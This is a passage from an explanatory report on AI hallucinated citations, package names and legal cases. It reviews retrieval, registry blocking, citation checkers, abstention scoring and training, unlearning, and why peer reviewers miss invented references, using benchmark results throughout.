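In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a bibliographic index for papers on RFM analysis before the model writes, and adds the records it finds to the prompt. The model can then copy a real reference instead of composing one. This fails if the search returns the wrong papers or the model ignores the right ones.

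To correct a model's draft, the software searches the index for the false title and may find the real article "RFM and CLV: Using Iso-Value Curves for Customer Base Analysis". The model then replaces its reference with the real one, which may not support the point it is cited for.

With blocking, the software finds no record of the false title and deletes the reference or asks the model to try again. It can also block unregistered names while the model is writing, by giving zero probability to any token that can't lead to a registered name. In the earlier example of the 120-package registry, this would cut the share of answers that name a nonexistent package from 8% to zero. The model would still be guessing on 10% of requests, though, and the real package it names might do the wrong job.

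### Documentation for cloud services

Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, tested retrieval with the benchmark CloudAPIBench. Each of its 622 Python tasks requires one call to an Amazon or Microsoft cloud service. The researchers classed a function as rare if it appears up to 10 times in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code, and as common if it appears more than 100 times. A call was valid if its arguments fitted the real function.

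Without documentation, OpenAI's GPT-4o made valid calls for 93.66% of common functions but only 38.58% of rare ones. Of its failed calls to rare functions, 53% named a function that doesn't exist, 34% used the right function with the wrong arguments, and 13% used a real function that didn't fit the task. Blocking nonexistent names could therefore have prevented only about half of these failures.

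In the retrieval test, the model first drafted a call. The software used the draft to search for documentation and added the result to the prompt. The model then rewrote the call. To see what poor retrieval does, the researchers made the search return the right function's documentation only half the time. The table shows GPT-4o's share of valid calls.

| Method | Common functions | Medium | Rare functions | All |
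|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% | 66.4% |
| Retrieval every time | 54.6% | 53.3% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Retrieval only when needed | 94.2% | 82.0% | 55.4% | 74.6% |

Retrieving every time raised the result for rare functions to 47.94% but lowered it by 39 points for common ones, because irrelevant documentation led the model to miss calls it otherwise got right. Four open models lost 18–26 points on common functions. The search was deliberately poor, so these losses don't show how much a well-built product would lose. In tests with StarCoder2-3B, a small open model, retrieval stopped lowering results for common functions once the search was right more than 80% of the time.

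The selective method retrieves documentation when an index of real functions doesn't contain the drafted name, or when the least probable token in that name has a probability below 0.8. With GPT-4o, it retrieved documentation for 3% of tasks with common functions and 51% of tasks with rare ones. The index check catches nonexistent names even when the model is confident, and the probability check can catch a real function that the model only guessed.

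The index alone was less effective. With StarCoder2-3B, it preserved performance on common functions, but only 36% of calls to rare functions were valid, compared with 46% when the model retrieved documentation every time. The model sometimes drafted a real but unsuitable function, or the right function with the wrong arguments, which the check did not catch.

Supplying a function's name also helped much less than showing how to call it. When the search always found the right function, supplying only the name raised StarCoder2-3B's overall share of valid calls from 42% to 53%. Adding a list of the function's arguments instead raised it to 87%. The full documentation raised it to 89% but was about 13 times as long as the list.

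### Using the invented name as a search query

A model may never have seen a software project's private functions, and public documentation doesn't cover them. *De-Hallucinator* (Eghbali, 2024) uses the model's own wrong guess to find these functions.

In the paper's example, a developer wants a function that returns the documents most relevant to a keyword. The model sorts the documents by `x.score`, which doesn't exist. Another file in the project contains what the model needs, a function called `relevance`. De-Hallucinator finds it as follows:

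1. Before the developer starts, the software collects the names and descriptions of the project's functions, classes and attributes. It converts each into a vector v, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The model drafts the code, including `x.score`.
3. The software converts each line of the draft into a vector u and looks for the entries with the highest cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.
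4. It adds the best matches to the prompt, and the model rewrites the code using `relevance`.

Searching with only the developer's unfinished code found `find_by_keyword`, which the code already used. The invented name worked better because it described what the missing function should do. The habit of choosing conventional names caused the error but also made it easier to repair. A search for similar spellings would probably have failed, since "score" and "relevance" are spelled so differently.

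With De-Hallucinator, four code-completion models recovered a 24–61% larger share of correct API uses. These gains are relative, so an increase from 20% to 30% would count as 50%. The models are old by current standards, and coding agents can now search a project's files themselves.

*Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (2025) notes that the method relies on detailed descriptions of the project's functions. It also works best when the function the model is looking for exists. If the project had no function for measuring relevance, the search would still return the closest match, and the model might use it.

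### Legal research tools

Companies that sell legal research tools have promoted retrieval as a cure for invented cases. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three such tools between March and May 2024 for *Hallucination-Free?*, which a law journal published in 2025. They asked each tool 202 questions, including some from the bar exam, some about recent changes in the law and some with false premises.

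An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. Refusals and correct answers without sources counted as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieval. But Ask Practical Law AI's low rate is mostly due to its many incomplete answers. Among complete answers, the hallucination rate was about 46% for Ask Practical Law AI, 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI. The researchers deliberately made the questions difficult, so these rates don't show how often the tools erred in everyday use.

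Few of the errors seem to involve invented cases. The study counts all hallucinations together, but it describes 20 in detail, and none of them relies on a nonexistent case. The closest is a Westlaw answer that cited a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. Most of the others misread real sources or relied on law that no longer applied, and four of Westlaw's answers stated the opposite of what a court had decided. But these examples aren't a random sample, and the researchers mention a separate 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases from 2025.

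The causes also differed between tools. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often after the search had found relevant documents. A better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw.

Retrieval can attach a real case to an invented name. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case with an opinion by another judge. The researchers suggest that the search matched the word "judge" and the plaintiff's name, William Luther. The citation would pass an existence check even though the answer is false.

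Both companies have since released newer tools. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT on 200 questions about American law. The products averaged 80% accuracy, compared with 71% for a group of lawyers, according to Vals AI's *Alexi* (2025). But the market leaders were missing, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out, so these results don't show whether the Lexis and Westlaw tools have improved.

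A court case from April 2026 shows that real sources are still being misused. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer filed a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw tool. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that the authorities cited in the brief were real, but some quotations were false. The court held that the lawyer had still failed in his duty to verify the brief.

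### References from models that can search

Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether web search helps models write correct references. For each of 931 real papers, they gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and author names and asked for the reference in BibTeX, a format that reference software can read. If a paper had three or more authors, they named only the first. Because the models were told which paper to cite, the test measures errors in the details, not how often models invent papers.

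83.6% of the fields were correct, but only 50.9% of the references had no errors. If the errors had been spread at random, only about 23% of the references would have had none, so the errors must cluster in some references. The most common problem was missing information, which affected 10.1% of fields, while 1.8% had invented details.

Search didn't make up for gaps in memory. The models got 92.7% of citation fields right for highly cited papers and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, even though they searched for more than 97% of the recent ones. For recent papers, they gave the right page numbers only 41.4% of the time.

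Rao and Callison-Burch then tested clibib, a correction tool that retrieves a paper's record from bibliographic databases without using a language model. In one version, GPT-5 and Claude could call the tool while searching. This raised their combined accuracy from 80.9% to 85.3%, but 4.8% of previously correct fields became wrong. In the other version, all three models drafted their references using web search, clibib looked up each paper's record, and the models used the records to revise their drafts. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 91.5%, the share of fully correct references rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and only 0.8% of correct fields became wrong.

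The researchers attribute the better result to separating search from revision. But the second version also had an easier task, because the software used each paper's known web address or DOI, while the models in the first version had to find these themselves. The researchers had also used clibib to compile many of the correct answers, which probably favours it. The 91.5% is best read as what correction can achieve when the right paper is already known.

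Correcting an invented reference is harder because there is no right record to find. Before asking a model to revise a reference, the software checks whether two titles are similar enough by dividing the number of distinct words they share by the number of distinct words in both. It requires a score of at least 0.3. The false RFM title and the real 2005 title share "RFM", "CLV", "using" and "customer". Ignoring "and" and "for", they contain 13 distinct words between them, so the score is

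4/13 ≈ 0.31.

The real paper would pass as a match for the invented one. The model would then compare the titles again, and if it also mistook the two papers for the same one, it would replace the invented reference with a real one that the draft did not draw on.

### Automated citation checkers

Citation checkers look for faulty references in finished documents. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tried five checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong authors, wrong DOIs and references they couldn't verify.

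| Checker | Faulty references found | Faulty references missed | Sound references flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 1 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 2 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 4 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 9 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 15 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one faulty reference but flagged about half of the 71 sound ones. Badalova and Mayr blame such errors on mistakes in reading PDF files, gaps in databases and incomplete records. HalRef expects papers in the format of one group of conferences, which may partly explain its many false alarms. The test was small, and 26 of the 33 faulty references came from a single document.

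False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary papers, where faulty references are much rarer than in this test. An audit of 111 million references estimated that 0.2–1.9% of references in 2025 were to nonexistent works. If 1% of 10,000 references were faulty, Hallucinator would find about 88 of the 100 faulty ones at the rates in the table. It would also flag about 3,900 sound ones, so only about one warning in 45 would be right.

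Checkers for legal citations have a similar problem. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into excerpts from real briefs, added false case summaries written by language models, and tested five models as checkers. GPT-5, with access to search tools, found 84.4% of the errors. This share is its recall, R. The researchers also report an F1 score of 55.0%, which combines recall with precision, P, the share of warnings that are right:

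F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Precision works out to about 41%, so more than half of the warnings were false. GPT-5 was weakest at spotting wrong page references, finding only 52.8% of them. The researchers attribute some failures to a lack of free access to page numbers and other legal data. People without a subscription to a commercial database also lack this access.

The best checker reliably detected nonexistent cases, but the researchers had created these by changing volumes, reporters or page numbers to implausible values. Citations that models invent usually look more plausible, so they may be harder to detect.

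### What an existence check can't settle

An existence check can't show that a source supports the claim attached to it. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that 933 (42%) of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database in October 2026 involved a real authority cited for something it didn't support. Even a source that contains the claim may carry little weight. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) notes that a blog post, a dissenting opinion and a binding statute can't justify the same legal claim.

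Limiting a model to real sources may encourage this error if the right source is missing. *Commit or Abstain?* tested this with excerpts from court opinions that cited a case. Models had to choose which legal rule the cited case stood for, or answer that none of the options was right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, a similar rule from another case replaced the correct one. Six generative models chose a wrong rule in 38–86% of these questions. Jev, a model designed to give a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30%, but it also rejected 26% of the correct rules when they were present. The test was multiple-choice and involved little or no reasoning, so these rates may not apply to full research tools.

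If a registry is incomplete, blocking names it doesn't list also removes real works. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, clibib found no record for 11.1% of lookups overall and 18.2% of lookups for artificial intelligence papers, many of which were preprints or workshop papers. New and obscure works are the hardest for models to recall and the most likely to be missing from an index.

Registries can also contain false entries or return misleading matches. Westlaw and Lexis briefly included the text of the invented Varghese decision and have sometimes linked an invented case to the real case with the same citation, as UNC Law Library reports. A loose search for the name could find Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings, a real and unrelated case from 2008.

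An invented package name also passes the check once someone has registered it, as people had done for about 1% of the names in Churilov's study. Checking the registration date would help, because a model can't have learned about a package from training data that ended before the package first appeared. If the model named such a package from memory, it may have invented a name that someone later registered. This check would wrongly flag new packages that the model had found by searching, and it would miss malicious packages already in the registry before training.

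## Scoring and training models to abstain

A model that can't consult a registry can still avoid inventing a name by saying "I don't know". Models often guess instead, partly because most tests give no credit for abstaining. Developers can change the scoring or train a model to abstain, but both remedies depend on how well the model can tell its guesses from its knowledge.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

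Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average. Even a random guess at someone's birthday scores an average of 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such scoring, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer. They expect some questions to remain unanswerable however well a model searches or reasons, so more capable models will still face this incentive.

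Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, most questions were included only if they made GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate. In a second run, the researchers also told the models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should guess if unsure.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
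| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In the first run, o4-mini ranked higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy even though it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini ranked higher.

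The two runs also give a rough estimate of how many right answers GPT-5-mini lost by abstaining. Guessing raised the share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 55.9 points, so about one in eleven of the extra answers was right.

Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards. Only WildBench, which grades answers to real users' requests, gave any credit for "I don't know". That reply could still get only a 3 or 4 on its ten-point scale for being unhelpful, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could get a 5 or 6.

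### The abstention threshold

Suppose that a test gives one point for a right answer, takes away L points for a wrong one and gives zero for abstaining. The expected score for answering is

p − L(1 − p).

Answering is better than abstaining if this is above zero. Rearranging p(1 + L) > L gives the rule

answer only if p > L/(1 + L).

The table applies the rule to a model with a 60% chance of being right.

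| Penalty L | Answer only above | Expected score at 60% | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | Abstain |

A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving partial credit for abstaining. For example, if a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0, answering is also worthwhile only when the model has more than a 75% chance of being right.

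The right penalty for an error depends on the harm it would do. Kalai and colleagues note that a false capacity limit for an elevator is more harmful than an invented meaning for an acronym. Likewise, an invented package name in a command that a coding agent will run automatically should carry a higher penalty than an invented title in a reading list.

### When the model is overconfident

The rule requires the true chance of being right, but a model has only an estimate. Suppose that a model is 95% sure of its answers but right only 40% of the time. With L = 3, its estimate implies an expected score of

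0.95 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.8,

but its actual average is

0.40 − 3 × 0.60 = −1.4.

The model would have done better to abstain every time. At its true accuracy of 40%, answering is worthwhile only if the penalty L is below 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67, but at its estimated accuracy of 95%, answering looks worthwhile until L reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19. For any penalty between these two values, the model answers and loses points on average.

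A naming convention can cause this kind of overconfidence when it strongly suggests one name that nobody has used. Telling the model that errors are heavily penalized gives it no new information about whether the name exists. A penalty can help developers choose between models, but it won't prevent these inventions unless something also corrects the model's confidence.

### Open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rules in the question, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

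In February 2026, they tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a stated rubric. They also tested whether each kind of scoring would encourage developers to adopt a simple consistency check:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model judges whether the two answers are consistent.
3. If they are, the system returns the first answer. If not, it returns "I don't know".

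The table shows the results when no rubric was stated. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores at L = 0 and L = 1.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed many wrong answers but also some right ones, so it would lower every model's score on a leaderboard that counts only accuracy. GPT-5's share of right answers fell by 7 percentage points, while its share of wrong answers fell by 30.

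With an open rubric, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested (L = 0, 1, 3 and 9). For example, GPT-5's score at L = 1 rose from 0.18 to 0.30. The gains at L = 0 were only 0.01 or 0.02 and came from a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

Even without the check, stating the penalty at L = 1 raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at L = 3 and L = 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. Under the stated scoring at L = 3, an answer was worthwhile only if it had more than a 75% chance of being right, but fewer than 75% of each model's attempted answers were right.

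The consistency check can catch guesses that vary, but like other checks that rely on agreement, it usually misses an invented name that the model repeats. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that abstains well when the scoring rule is stated may still guess in ordinary use.

### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

The most direct way to teach abstention is to show a model examples of it:

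1. Developers collect questions with known answers and ask the model each one several times.
2. They measure how often the model is right on each question.
3. They keep the correct answer as the target for questions the model usually gets right, and use "I don't know" as the target for the rest.
4. They fine-tune the model to produce these targets.

Meta used a version of this method for Llama 3. The target responses have to reflect which questions the particular model can answer correctly, because examples made for a stronger model would train a weaker one to answer questions it would get wrong. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts carries a similar risk. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Gekhman and colleagues that it can reduce hallucinations at first but increase them later.

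The cutoff in the third step determines how many right answers the model gives up. If developers want the model to behave as if L were 3, they would use "I don't know" as the answer to every question it gets right less than 75% of the time. For a question it gets right in six out of ten attempts, this removes four wrong answers and six right ones.

The method also needs a way to distinguish questions whose answers the model knows from those whose answers it doesn't. In the 2025 surname experiment, stronger associations made models trained this way refuse fewer questions about unknown people and more about known people.

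### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning does not require a target answer for every question. It works from the model's own attempts:

1. The model produces several answers to a question.
2. A grader marks each one as right, wrong or an abstention.
3. The software assigns a reward of 1, −L or 0.
4. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

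Suppose ten attempts include four right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know". The table shows how far each reward is from the average.

| Penalty L | Average reward | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | +0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 1 | −0.1 | +1.1 | −0.9 | +0.1 |
| 3 | −1.1 | +2.1 | −1.9 | +1.1 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, training discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer. A penalty of 1 or 3 makes training encourage abstention, though less than a right answer. Training can't encourage abstention if the model never abstains in any of its attempts, so developers may first need to fine-tune it on some examples of abstention.

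A penalty during training can correct overconfidence in a way that a penalty stated in a test can't, because the model's parameters change in response to its actual errors. But this may correct only its average confidence. Suppose that 1,000 training requests each suggest one conventional package name, that 400 of these names exist, and that the model can't tell which. With L = 3, answering every request would score

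400 − 3 × 600 = −1,400.

Refusing all 1,000 would score zero, so training should favour it. That would prevent 600 inventions but lose 400 real packages. If the model could learn to keep 360 of the real names and only 60 of the invented ones, it would score 360 − 180 = 180. The number of real packages lost to abstention therefore depends mainly on whether the model can separate real names from invented ones, not on the size of the reward.

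The SimpleQA results for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini show that a model can make far fewer errors without giving many fewer right answers. GPT-5-mini's rate of wrong answers was 56 percentage points lower than o4-mini's, and its rate of right answers was only 4.6 points lower. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding abstention.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

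Developers can also have a model give a name together with a probability, q, that it is right. They then need a reward that is highest when q matches the true chance, p. One such reward comes from the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y − (q − y)².

The first part rewards being right, and the second penalises the distance between the stated confidence and the outcome. A model that is right 40% of the time but always states 95% has an average reward of

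0.40 − (0.40 × 0.05² + 0.60 × 0.95²) ≈ −0.14.

If it states 40% instead, the average rises to 0.16. In general, the best choice is q = p, which gives an average reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

In each round of training with this reward, the model gives an answer and a probability, a grader checks the answer, and the software adjusts the model towards responses with higher rewards. After training, users or other software can apply different cutoffs without retraining the model. A coding agent might discard package names with a probability below 90%, while someone looking for ideas might accept names above 30%.

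A well-calibrated model may still fail to separate real names from invented ones. In the example of 1,000 package names, it could state 40% confidence for every name. A 75% cutoff would then hide all 400 real packages along with the 600 invented ones.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, in June 2025. Most models on its leaderboard then had calibration errors above 70%. More recent models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, can still be overconfident.

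### Scores of current models

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark whose current version dates from October 2026, tests factual recall in fields such as business, law, health and software engineering. It reports three main measures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- **Net score** is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the same as setting L to 1. It runs from −100 to 100.
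- **Hallucination rate** is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals.

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give the right one, not the share of all its answers that are false.

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (Xhigh), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5 (Xhigh), 66% |
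| Net score (higher is better) | Gemini 4 Carbon (High), 54 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Max), 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max), 46 |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Gemini 4 Argon (High), 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon (High), 11% | Command A+, 14% |

Fable 5.1 at its Max setting answered 68% of questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it was wrong on about 22%. It declined or only partly answered the other 10%, which makes its hallucination rate 22/32, or about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and hallucination rate imply that it was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%.

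Which model is better therefore depends on how serious an error is. The next table scores the same answers under different error penalties. A score of 100 means every answer is right.

| Model | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 68 | 46 | about 2 | about −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | about 59 | 54 | about 45 | about 18 |

Fable leads when errors carry no penalty, but Carbon leads once the penalty L exceeds about 0.5. Either model might abstain more if the question stated a high penalty, so these results are not predictions of how the models would score under an open rubric.

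A model with a low hallucination rate can also leave many questions unanswered. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate but isn't among the top three on net score, so it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. It must have declined or only partly answered most of the rest.

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the first version of AA-Omniscience, with 6,000 questions, even leading models scored only slightly above zero. The top score is now 54, even though version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists *AA-Omniscience v1.1* as one of nine tests in the company's main ranking, so at least one prominent leaderboard now penalises wrong answers.

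Newer models don't always abstain more. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, but its net score is slightly lower, so wrong answers increased slightly more than right ones. Mythos 5.1 therefore does better than Mythos 5 at L = 0, about the same at L = 1 and clearly worse at L = 3.

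*Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises an earlier model's results on 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's internal set of difficult factual questions. The model, Claude Mythos Preview, answered 60.1% correctly, was unsure on 12.9% and got the remaining 27.0% wrong, for a net score of 33.1. At L = 3, the score would be about −21.

All these scores come from factual questions, not from tests of whether models invent entities. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, says that software generates the questions from factual statements in source texts. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* describes a revised version of SimpleQA in which 76% of the answers are dates, people, numbers or places. A wrong answer to such a question is usually a false statement about something real, so a model could do well on these tests and still invent package names.

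### Unlearning invented package names

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, tested a training method on invented names themselves. Their method, adaptive unlearning, teaches a model to replace nonexistent Python packages with real ones, not to abstain. It works as follows:

1. The model writes code for a set of prompts and lists the packages the code needs.
2. Software looks up each package name in a saved copy of the PyPI registry.
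3. Training raises the probability of the real names, lowers that of the invented ones and keeps the surrounding text close to what the model wrote before.
4. After several rounds of training on the same answers, the model produces new ones, and the process starts again.
5. When a prompt no longer produces invented names, or after five rounds of new answers, the model rewords it and training continues with the new version.

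To lower the probability of an invented name, the researchers use a loss that simplifies to

log(1 + r^β).

Here r is the name's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, and β controls the strength of the effect. The loss approaches zero as the name becomes unlikely, so suppressing the name further lowers the loss less and less. Gradient ascent, an older method, has no such limit and can damage a model's other abilities.

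The researchers tested two older DeepSeek coding models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters. The table gives the share of package names that the models invented and their average scores on four coding benchmarks.

| Method | 7B: invented | 7B: coding | 16B: invented | 16B: coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.2% | 67.0% | 27.8% | 77.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 7.2% | 67.0% | 13.8% | 77.4% |
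| Adaptive unlearning | 2.6% | 68.6% | 6.1% | 73.2% |

Adaptive unlearning removed 88% of the inventions in the smaller model and 78% in the larger one, but it lowered the larger model's coding score by 4.2 percentage points. Gradient ascent halved the larger model's rate of invention and barely lowered its coding score, so in this test it was the better choice for anyone unwilling to give up coding ability.

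Training the smaller model worked better when it made real package names more likely and invented ones less likely. When it did only one of these, about 12% of the model's package names were still invented. In one example, the model at first recommended the nonexistent packages `wsgi` and `asgi` for a web framework. By the end of training, it favoured `uvicorn` and `wsgiref`. `wsgiref` comes with Python and needs no installation, so a name that passes the registry check isn't always a useful recommendation.

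The 40 unseen test prompts were ChatGPT's rewordings of the 20 training tasks, which the researchers had chosen because they produced many invented packages. The correct packages were therefore largely the ones that training had already reinforced, which made the test easier than it sounds. The results show that the improvement holds when prompts are reworded, but not that it extends to new tasks. Rewording prompts during training did help. Without it, more than 10% of names in the test were invented, compared with 3.9% after six rewordings.

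The changes also extended further beyond package names than the 7B model's coding score suggests. The researchers measured how far its output probabilities had moved from the original model's, using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 1.42 for package recommendations, 0.99 for other instructions and 0.08 for ordinary code. The researchers did not test whether the change on other instructions made the model worse at general tasks.

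Simpler training can also achieve low rates of invented packages. *PackMonitor* (2026) reports that earlier fine-tuning on data without such packages reduced the rate to as little as 2.66% for some models. The figure comes from a different set of prompts, so it doesn't show which method is better.

Adaptive unlearning needs a registry only during training, so it is useful for models that later run without one. Spracklen and colleagues suggest that it could also work for bibliographic databases, but a model that has learned only to name real papers may still name a paper when it should abstain.

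## Why human reviewers miss plausible inventions

At least three reviewers assessed each paper that NeurIPS accepted in 2025, yet some cite works that don't exist. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list 100 false references from 53 papers. They work for GPTZero, which sells software for checking references.

The likely explanation has four steps:

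1. Reviewers tend to judge a reference by whether it looks familiar and well formed.
2. An invented reference usually looks familiar and well formed too.
3. Only a separate search can show whether the work exists.
4. Reviewers, editors and authors often leave that search to one another.

Surveys and interviews support the claims about searching and responsibility fairly well. The claim that reviewers rely on appearance has only indirect support.

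### Judging a reference by how it looks

In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 reviewers and surveyed 203 more in AI and human–computer interaction. The interviewees generally trusted citations unless something made them suspicious. Some skipped background citations if the surrounding argument seemed reasonable or matched what they already knew. One said reviewers can't verify 90% of the citations in a field they don't know well.

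These interviews mainly concern whether a source supports a claim, not whether it exists. In the survey, reviewers who considered citations more trustworthy reported checking more of them, which complicates the idea that trust stops people from checking. Checking may build trust, or conscientious reviewers may be more likely to report both. Fewer than 5% of the people invited completed the survey, so the respondents may not be typical.

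Authors who use language models can make the same mistake before a reviewer sees the paper. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), some users said they checked a model's answers only when the answers seemed wrong or unclear. Such users have no reason to check a false reference that is well formed.

A direct test would show reviewers real and invented references and measure how well the reviewers could tell them apart without searching. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, ran a similar test with news articles. Their 1,054 participants couldn't reliably distinguish text by language models from text by people. Participants who reported more expertise were more accurate, and accuracy fell after about 30 judgments, which is fewer than the number of entries in many reference lists. This is weak evidence about references, because recognising a machine's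 writing is a different task from recognising a nonexistent paper.

### The false references at NeurIPS

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted GPTZero's 100 references by their most obvious fault.

| Main fault | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing matches a real work | 66 | A paper on "event spatio-temporal" transformers that the named conference never published |
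| Real and false details mixed | 27 | A real paper with two authors missing, a false one added and the wrong conference |
| Identifier belongs to another paper | 4 | A working arXiv number that leads to a paper with a different title and authors |
| Unfilled placeholder | 2 | A paper by "Firstname Lastname and Others" |
| Plausible but nonexistent title | 1 | A paper on GPT-2 attributed to "Nanda, N.", probably a real specialist |

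Some of the 27 mixed references have titles that identify a real paper, so they are not inventions as defined here, but they can be especially hard to notice. One credits Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba with "DeepFM", a real paper by other researchers. The authors, conference and year match a paper that Kingma and Ba did write. A machine learning reviewer would probably recognise both the names and the title without noticing that they don't belong together.

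Ansari also gave each of the 100 references a secondary fault, most often a plausible title (63) or a misleading identifier (29). The method required two faults per reference, which guaranteed Ansari's conclusion that all 100 deceive in more than one way. Ansari did all the coding alone and inferred reviewers' shortcuts from the references, without observing any reviewers.

Plausibility can't be the whole explanation, because some of the references were obviously false. Besides "Firstname Lastname", the list includes a paper by "John Smith and Jane Doe" and several arXiv numbers that end in "XXXX". A careful reviewer should have questioned these entries. Since they passed, it seems that nobody read those reference lists closely, so an invention could have passed without being plausible.

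A false reference can also survive from one version of a paper to the next, as may have happened in one of Ansari's examples. Ansari found the reference in an early preprint by Beltran and colleagues and suggests that a language model learned it there. But the preprint and the NeurIPS paper have the same subject and the same distinctive name, "NFL-BA", so they are probably versions of the same work. The authors may have kept their earlier mistake.

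### Why a separate search is rare

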